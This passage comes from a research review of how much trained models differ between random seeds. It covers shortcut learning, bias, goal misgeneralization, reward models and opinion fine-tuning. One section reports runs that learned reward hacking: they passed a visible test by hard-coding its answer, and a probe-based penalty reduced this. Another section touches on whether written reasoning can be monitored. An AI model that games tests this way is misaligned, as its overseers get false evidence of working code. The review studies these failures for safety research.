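| Score for a false but welcome answer | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Run A favours truth and run B favours approval. If the software draws both initial weights from the same distribution, half of all runs will favour truth and half will favour approval, and no test on data like the training data can distinguish the two groups.

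A few answers that are true but unwelcome are enough to remove the ambiguity. If they make up 1 percent of the training answers and have the label +1, gradient updates also change the difference between the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and updates that use the whole dataset, run B starts to favour truth after 15 updates, and every run eventually reaches weights of 1 and 0.

Runs can also agree when the data remain ambiguous. If the original dataset records truth as ±2 instead of ±1, *w*ₐ changes twice as fast. Runs that start near zero then finish with weights near 0.4 and 0.2, and they all give a true but unwelcome answer a score of about +0.6. If approval had the larger values instead, the runs would all favour approval.

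Teney and colleagues found this kind of agreement in a real network. They built images from four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, any one tile was enough to predict the label. In each of four tests, only one tile still predicted it. A network trained in the usual way scored about 99 percent when the handwritten digit was the predictive tile and about 50 percent, or chance, on the other three tests. Teney and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple features. When they trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features, they obtained models that could use the other tiles.

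They found something similar when classifying tissue images from several hospitals as tumour or normal. Earlier researchers had trained a full network on this data with ten seeds, and accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze one of those networks and retrained only its final layer. Accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4 percent, with almost no variation between seeds. When they added their penalties, the best of 12 final layers reached 81.6 percent using the same frozen network. They needed labelled images from the new hospitals to identify that layer, but changing the seed had never produced it. Low variance between runs therefore doesn't prove that the training data determine a trait.

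### What changing only the seed did

D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model several times, confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, and then gave them stress tests. Some stress tests compared performance across subgroups, some used shifted inputs, such as blurred photographs, and others changed one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, to see whether the output changed.

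Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that spread, we would expect the best and worst of the 50 models to be about 11 points apart. Sampling noise on the 50,000 test photographs can explain less than 0.2 points of the standard deviation, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the models. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted images.

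In one experiment, researchers compared ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in their random initialization at the fine-tuning stage. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but this difference in sample size would not readily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

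In another medical case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The models scored similarly on the ordinary test, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in seed changed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or times. Models could use the time stamp as a shortcut, but in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without it did just as well on the ordinary test.

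In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one run, roughly tripled that run's error but barely affected a run with different random weights. If large models behave similarly, an attack that works on one run may fail on another run with the same configuration, and a run that resists known attacks may be vulnerable to others.

### Shortcuts in language

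McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported an earlier case of this in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test pairs, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of these pairs on average.

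A model can do well on this task by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with sentences on which it fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The models' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, with a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50 percent. On related sentences with an added prepositional phrase, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

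Accuracy varied little between runs in many other categories. The runs were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, and their accuracy on passive sentences never exceeded 4 percent. A developer who knew about the shortcut could have predicted poor average performance on swapped sentences, but not which runs would do better.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT, fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained copies 20 times. Accuracy on the shortcut tests was again nearly unrelated to ordinary accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.07). Results on different kinds of stress test were also only weakly related in most cases, so a run that avoids one shortcut may well rely on another.

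### Gender stereotypes across pretraining seeds

The early evidence closest to values concerns gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked, for various professions, whether each run rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman. They measured stereotyping as the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, while ordinary performance stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

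This experiment roughly shows how much variation researchers miss when they repeat only fine-tuning. Judging by the reported variance ratios for this task and a similar one on pronouns, the pretraining seed accounted for 26 to 30 percent of the variance in stereotyping. Repeating pretraining as well would produce a standard deviation 16 to 20 percent larger than repeating fine-tuning alone. These figures are very uncertain because the experiment used only five pretraining seeds.

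In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained models from 25 different seeds. They froze each model and trained five small classifiers on top of it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences covered 60 occupations, and grammar and context were enough to identify the right person. Accuracy was 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between a model's gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Some of this variation came from training the classifiers, but Sellam and colleagues found that pretraining itself also contributed a large amount.

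They then continued pretraining each model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which weakens the link between occupation and gender. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 and the range narrowed to between 0.0 and 0.4, while accuracy hardly changed. Training on data aimed at the trait lowered its average and seems to have made the runs more alike, though they still differed.

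Training from scratch on the swapped text lowered the average further, to 0.19, but this drop could have been due to chance. The p-value was 0.005 when Sellam and colleagues accounted only for the choice of seeds, 0.053 when they accounted only for the choice of occupations, and 0.132 when they accounted for both. A researcher who ignored either source of uncertainty could have claimed an improvement without enough evidence.

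### Group fairness and the last batches of training

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues investigated why fairness scores vary so much between runs. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict whether a person has a high income. Their main fairness score averages the gap between women and men in how often the model correctly predicts a high income and the gap in how often it wrongly predicts one.

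In 50 training runs with different initial weights but the same data order, the fairness scores rose and fell together during training (an average correlation of 0.94). In 50 runs with the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and predictions for them changed almost twice as often as for any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 partly or fully trained models with different histories and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The models' fairness scores converged within about one pass through the data. In this setting, the scores depended largely on the latest examples and shifted as training continued, so a single run moved through nearly the same range of scores as a collection of separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose estimating the spread across runs from successive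 checkpoints of one run, which in their comparison took one-fiftieth of the computation needed to train 50 runs.

That would show how far apart runs lie using little compute, but it may not carry over to language models. Ganesh and colleagues kept training for 200 passes after accuracy had settled, while language model developers often stop after one or a few passes and shrink the learning rate towards the end. Data order may also dominate only in small networks. In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen and by Dodge and colleagues, initial weights mattered about as much as data order.

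### Newer models

These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and BERT is tiny by current standards, but more recent work has repeated parts of them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tuning runs, differing only in seed, for each combination of base model and dataset, and reports how harmful the resulting models' responses were. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The direction of the change was therefore more predictable from the configuration than its size. Dolly was not designed to teach a model what to refuse, so we should expect runs to differ on a trait like this.

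*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) states that the effect of fine-tuning randomness on behavioural measures such as bias is largely unexplored, and it compares cognitive biases across only three seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues' pretraining runs had similar test scores, but this is compatible with the BERT results, since McCoy and colleagues' runs also had similar scores until they were tested on sentences designed to separate them.

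### Does scale remove the ambiguity?

Larger and more varied datasets should contain more cases where competing rules disagree, and each such case rules out some of the models in F\*. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on more kinds of sentence could make runs more consistent. Teney and colleagues agree that varied data can help, such as data from several environments or pairs of examples that differ in one relevant detail. But they argue that more data of the same kind, or a larger network, will not supply the missing information.

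*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers weak evidence that larger datasets reduce variation between runs. Across five seeds, the variance of accuracy was 18.2 squared points on RTE, a small entailment task, and 0.07 on QQP, a much larger task about duplicate questions. The researchers suggest that dataset size or simpler decision boundaries could explain the difference. However, the usual RTE validation set is so small that sampling noise could account for up to half of the RTE variance. The tests also used ordinary inputs, not shifted ones.

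D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly by comparing ResNet-50 with BiT, a much larger classifier first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
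| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Disagreement between two runs on ImageNet | 16.0 | 6.4 |
| Disagreement between two runs on ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.3 |

The larger model was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and two of its runs disagreed about half as often on ObjectNet. Its runs differed less on pixelated photographs but more on the other two stress tests. Some of that increase may be because ResNet-50's accuracy was so low (9 percent on altered contrast) that its runs had little room to differ.

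The two sets of runs are also not fully comparable. All 30 BiT runs started from one pretrained model, which excludes any variation from pretraining, and they used three different methods of setting the new weights, which may have added variation. The comparison shows that scale had not removed underspecification by 2020, but not how much remains in language models trained on far more text.

### When the argument applies to values

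The same argument applies to values when the training data do not distinguish between possible values. If nearly all the answers a developer rewards are both honest and pleasing, a model that favours honesty and one that favours approval fit the data equally well, and runs may differ when honesty and approval conflict. Similar ambiguity arises for agents that learn to reach a goal in a maze and for reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning.

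The argument is much weaker where the training data directly cover the choice. A developer who trains on thousands of consistent refusals to help with weapons should expect every run to refuse similar requests. Runs may still differ on disguised requests or on cases where refusing conflicts with another trained behaviour. The pronoun experiment suggests that even targeted data may leave some variation.

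McCoy and colleagues' runs differed by up to 66 points on swapped sentences, even though they all shared a base model. A shared base model could still make runs agree on questions that the fine-tuning data leave open, because pretraining may already have made one rule easier to learn, like the stronger feature in the two-weight example.

Before training, a developer can list pairs of values that might compete and count the examples in which they conflict. If there are few such examples, or their labels are inconsistent, runs might differ in which value they favour. The count can't show whether they will differ or which value a particular run will favour, so someone still has to test the finished model on conflicts. A small sample may be enough if it comes from the setting where people will use the model. In the hospital data, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on 1 percent of the new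 images, fewer than 1,000, correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the full set. For a general-purpose assistant, such a sample is hard to obtain because developers cannot foresee all the situations in which the assistant's values will conflict.

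## How often do reinforcement-learning runs end with different goals?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Here too, the training data can leave the intended goal ambiguous. If the reward is always at the right-hand end of a game level, the agent may learn to seek the reward or just to move right. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

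How often runs end with different goals seems to depend on how much easier one goal is to learn than the others. When one is much easier, most runs seem to learn it, whether or not it is intended. When two goals are about equally easy, runs can split between them, and the size of the split depends on the test.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the failure in modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

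In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. The trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

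Langosco and colleagues report that these behaviours were consistent across training seeds. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives feedback more often, as collecting keys does. A developer who noticed such a substitute could have predicted the typical outcome without knowing the seed.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying percentages of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. This resembles the two-weight example, in which a few true but unwelcome answers were enough to determine what every run learned.

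Agents still headed for the corner when the cheese was placed at random within a small region around it, so an imperfect correlation between the two was not enough to make agents pursue the cheese. This persisted until the region was quite large. The likely reason is that agents rarely have to choose between the two goals when the cheese is near the corner, but often do when a coin is placed at random.

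To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

*p*(τ | goal-directed) = sum over possible goals *R* of *p*(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*)

*p*(τ | not goal-directed) = sum over arbitrary policies *d* of *p*(τ | *d*) × prior(*d*)

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behavior is, on average, more likely to have come from a goal-directed agent than from a system without goals. The researchers calculated both probabilities for a small grid in which any square could be the goal. The probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so for the games they inferred goals from what the agents did.

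The CoinRun agent did not have one consistent goal even within a single run. It consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, which favoured staying there, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. But the actor had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, it walked through and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

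### Does the agent prefer colour or shape?

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour yellow. Because this is a percentage of trials, it does not show how many separately trained agents would prefer the gem.

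*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before giving it to the agent. In the levels they sampled, this completely erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. The agent had often chosen the gem when it could not see the line.

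They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Most experiments used 100 agents, and each agent faced the same 1,000 test levels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by how many steps an agent needed to reach either object, and preference by how often it reached one object before the other. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a rate of 80 percent, not 100, as a full preference.

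In the first experiment, agents trained on the yellow line chose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but were just as competent. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent.

The way a computer stores an image helps explain these results. Each pixel has three numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either red or green. These two channels are like the two features that always agree in the earlier example. On a black background, an agent that relied on only one channel should behave as follows.

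| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line looks as it did in training, so it takes the line | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem |
| Green | Only the gem is visible, so it takes the gem | Both are visible, and the line looks as it did in training, so it takes the line |

An agent that uses the green channel therefore appears to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although the agent has not changed. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would draw the wrong conclusion about its goal. The proportion of runs with a "colour goal" also depends on which line the researcher uses.

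This account predicts similar splits in the red-line and green-line tests, but in the first experiment most agents chose the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the textured backgrounds, whose colours are not evenly spread across the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two tests then gave much more similar results. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

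If the explanation is correct, the agents that most prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the second. With 1,000 test levels per agent, the sampling error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so it can't explain much of the remaining 44 percent. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned shape as well as colour.

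Another result is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents must have differed in some other way. The researchers could not explain the split.

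The seed controlled both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. The same software generated all the mazes, but the training data were not strictly identical, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from each source. Giving every agent the same mazes would only partly solve this, because agents with different weights move differently and would still learn from different experience.

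### A search for unusual agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels and so can be detected in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, recorded its preference and competence for each pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when the two lines were each pure red, green or blue. Two agents had no preference between white and yellow lines, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

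With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, some results will always look unusual by chance. One agent seemed to have circular preferences among three colours, but all the rates were between 45 and 50 percent, and the researchers attributed the pattern to chance. The agent that preferred the white gem is more convincing evidence of a real preference, because a strong preference over 1,000 levels is far outside sampling error. It is still very uncertain how common such agents are, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 percent.

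Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold if the model is retrained with a new seed. They acknowledge that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general. Colour channels matter little for language models, but the experiment shows that runs can differ in ways developers would not think to test.

### How a reward model scores answers

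For a language model, the reward often comes from a second network called a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. They then train the reward model to give each answer a score, so that differences in score predict people's choices:

probability that people prefer answer B to answer A = σ(score of B − score of A)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If B scores one point more than A, the predicted probability is 73 percent. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to every answer to a given prompt would change none of its predictions.

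In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models depend on their seeds. They used T5, a family of language models that is small and old by current standards. They pretrained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's helpfulness, and checking whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. The pretraining seed controlled both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, so here too the data differed slightly between runs.

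The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But they disagreed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For summaries and helpfulness, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

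A high score can mean that an answer is good or that the reward model has overrated it, so picking the highest-scoring answer from many favours both good answers and overrated ones. Other reward models scored the selected answers lower than the model that had picked them. The drop was larger when the other model came from a different pretraining run, and this was true at all three model sizes. Models from the same pretraining run apparently inherit some of the same errors and so tend to overrate the same answers. As in the earlier BERT experiments, repeating only the fine-tuning would understate how much runs can differ.

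The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the language model in training and measured the average correlation between the reward models' rankings. The correlation was lower for reward models from different pretraining runs, and it fell furthest when the language model was allowed to move far from its starting point. Training therefore leads the language model to produce unfamiliar answers on which the reward models disagree.

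Combining five reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem, particularly when each was pretrained with a different seed, but all five shared some errors. Training for factual consistency made summaries too short, training for quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. These errors come from the configuration, so changing the seed would not remove or reveal them.

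### Retraining the reward model changes the objective

More recently, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, all trained with the same data, hyperparameters and number of passes. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Banerjee et al. attribute such variation partly to the small size of preference datasets and partly to the randomness of short training runs.

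Differences in the models' scores for a single answer are weak evidence that they disagree about preferences. If the ten models had been trained with the Bradley–Terry objective alone, each could have had a different baseline score for the prompt and still ranked every pair of answers the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero, and their evidence on rankings does not depend on the baseline.

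Real disagreement between reward models matters because the reward model defines what the language model is trained to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure described earlier and λ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/λ).

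Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an honest answer and a flattering one. Reward model A scores the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.8, and reward model B does the reverse. The table shows how often the fully trained language model would give the honest answer.

| λ | Trained with reward model A | Trained with reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
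| 0.02 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

When the penalty is weak, a small difference between reward models leads to opposite behaviour. As in the two-weight example, both reward models could still score equally well on an ordinary test.

Rerunning only the reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, keeps the objective fixed, whereas rerunning the whole pipeline also trains a new reward model and so changes the objective, even when the configuration is identical. Estimates of between-run variance from rerunning only the reinforcement learning will therefore be too low for reruns of the whole pipeline. Reusing one reward model makes the runs more comparable, but its errors affect all of them, so agreement between them is not evidence that they have learned the intended goal.

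Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simulated choice among three options. The starting policy picked each option equally often, and training shifted it towards those with the highest estimated rewards. Because the estimates were noisy, the trained policy had a 39 percent chance of doing worse than the starting policy. When training shifted the policy less towards options with uncertain rewards, the chance fell to 0.15 percent.

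For each of several combinations of language model and reward source, they also trained 80 models with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 with their uncertainty-aware version. The uncertainty-aware runs consistently varied less in average reward, though the comparison didn't measure preferences. Part of the reduction may come from a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, since models that change less have less room to differ.

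### Reward hacking in ten runs

Programming tasks often use automatic tests instead of a learned reward model, so every run has the same reward function. Runs can still end very differently, because the model may learn to exploit a flaw in that function in one run but not in another. Exploiting such a flaw to get a high reward, instead of doing the intended task, is called reward hacking.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on short programming problems with an obvious loophole. The prompt included one test, and the rest were hidden. Code that passed the visible test earned a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for length, whether or not it solved the problem. The model could therefore earn the reward by writing code that just returned the answer shown in that test.

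The researchers trained ten runs with this reward and another ten with an added penalty. The penalty used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the model has cheated from the model's internal activations. The researchers subtracted ten times this probability from the reward, so an estimate above about 0.1 cancelled the reward for passing.

After 120 training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each run on 60 new problems. They classed a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5 percent of problems. They classed it as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests, and as honest otherwise.

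| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |

The one honest run without the penalty counts as honest only because of where the thresholds were set. It passed the visible test on 8 percent of problems and solved none, so it was close to collapse. In effect, no run without the penalty learned to solve the problems honestly. The seven hacking runs passed the visible test on 90 to 100 percent of problems, but each passed all the tests on only about one problem in 60.

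The thresholds matter in the penalised group too. One of its two hacking runs had a gap of 33 points, just over the limit, and solved 35 percent of the problems, as many as some of the honest runs. The other passed the visible test on 92 percent of the problems but solved only 7 percent. The penalty raised the average share of problems solved from about 1 percent to 29 percent, but the outcome of any single run remained uncertain.

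Seven of the ten runs hacked, which is compatible with a true hacking rate between about 35 and 93 percent. The difference in honest runs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test), but the evidence for a difference in hacking runs alone is weaker (p = 0.07).

Both groups used seeds 0 to 9, so we can compare each seed's outcome with and without the penalty. Of the two seeds that collapsed without the penalty, one produced an honest run with it and the other a hacking run. The seed that collapsed with the penalty had produced a hacking run without it. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a weak relationship between the outcomes.

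### An effect that changed sign

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model reaches its decisions, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and they measured how much the decision depended on the content of that reasoning.

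Mendi and Bent either cut the model's reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, then compared how often the model's decisions changed. Deleting the reasoning entirely would have been a misleading test, because without any reasoning the model spoke at almost every opportunity. In the original model, cutting the reasoning off changed 27.7 percent of decisions and filler changed 40.3 percent. The 12.6 percentage point difference measures how much half of the real reasoning helped preserve the original decision.

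They trained three runs with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with an extra reward when finishing the reasoning changed the decision.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With extra reward | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

With the simpler reward, the effect changed sign in the second run, where keeping half of the model's own reasoning altered more decisions than replacing it with filler. Each of the six results was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested it across conversations, so a researcher who had trained only one of these models would have had apparently solid evidence for that model's result.

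The extra reward appears to help if we compare the averages, or the first or second pair of runs, but to hurt if we compare the third pair. The standard deviation between runs with the simpler reward was about 9 points, larger than the 5.5-point difference between the averages. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat each training run as one observation.

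## How much do opinions and misalignment vary between fine-tuning runs?

Variation between runs seems to depend on how directly the training data address the trait. When Liu and colleagues trained models on political survey questions, runs that differed only in seed ended with similar scores, and changing the data had a far larger effect. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, so the data don't directly address most of it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for it in 12 open models with up to two seeds each. It found large differences between models, but two seeds are too few to show how much runs of the same model differ.

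### Training on eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues took their questions from OpinionQA, a collection built from Pew Research Center polls. They kept 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose answers on opposite sides of the scale, and built smaller sets for education and religion. For half of the questions in each set, they generated 25 rewordings to use as training data, and they kept the other half out of training.

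They made 11 versions of each training set, with the share of examples favouring the first group rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. In SFT, the model imitated the favoured answer, and in DPO, the favoured answer was the preferred one in each pair. In GRPO, the software picked one group's answer at random for each prompt, with the chosen probability, and rewarded the sampled answers that matched it.

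Liu and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways each: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data. They scored each model with the agreement measure described earlier, in which 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups.

After SFT on the party questions, Llama's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the share of Democratic examples in the training data. It rose most steeply around an even split, from 0.26 with 40 percent Democratic examples to 0.72 with 60 percent. The model thus exaggerated the imbalance in its data, which Liu and colleagues call amplification.

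Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question would score 1, not 0.6. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification shrank for all five paths but did not disappear. On questions that were not in the training data, scores shifted in the same direction but by less, and levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70 percent of the examples.

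### What changing the seed did

Liu and colleagues then repeated all five paths on the party questions with two more seeds. The seed controlled the order of the data, the starting values of the added weights, and the answers sampled in GRPO. For each mixture, they calculated the standard deviation of the agreement score across the three runs. They combined the 11 standard deviations by averaging their squares and taking the square root.

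| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

On Llama and OLMo, the spread was lowest when DPO directly followed SFT, but on Qwen it was slightly lower with GRPO in between. SFT followed by GRPO alone gave a much larger spread on Qwen and OLMo. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO also samples its own training answers, but the same path on Llama had one of the lowest spreads.

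We can express these figures as changes in the data. On Llama, moving from 40 to 60 percent Democratic examples in SFT changed the score by 0.46, or about 0.023 per percentage point. A standard deviation of 0.042 between seeds is therefore equivalent to changing the mixture by about two percentage points. For the other Llama paths, similar calculations give one to three and a half points. These are probably underestimates near an even mixture, because the combined figures include extreme mixtures, where scores are close to 0 or 1 and have little room to vary.

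The test used fixed questions and took each model's most probable answer, so two identical models would have scored the same. But 100 questions is a small sample, and Jordan's decomposition applies here too. If runs with the same overall leaning differed independently from question to question, their scores could have a standard deviation of up to 0.05. Eleven of the 15 figures in the table are below that limit. Most of the spread could therefore come from runs answering individual questions differently, rather than from some runs leaning further towards one party overall.

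Three seeds also give an imprecise estimate of spread. Combining 11 mixtures helps, but less than if they were independent, because runs with the same seed share random choices across mixtures and, in the longer paths, an earlier checkpoint. If the 11 mixtures were independent, the 95 percent interval for each figure would run from 0.77 to 1.42 times the estimate. If they all varied together, it would be as wide as the interval for three runs, from 0.52 to 6.28 times the estimate.

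This is also the easiest case for consistency, because the training data contained the answers to rewordings of every test question. Liu and colleagues did not report the spread between seeds on questions absent from training, where we would expect more variation because the training data underspecifies the answers. Their results therefore predict the average well for questions a developer has covered, but give little information about the spread on other questions.

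### How earlier stages affect later ones

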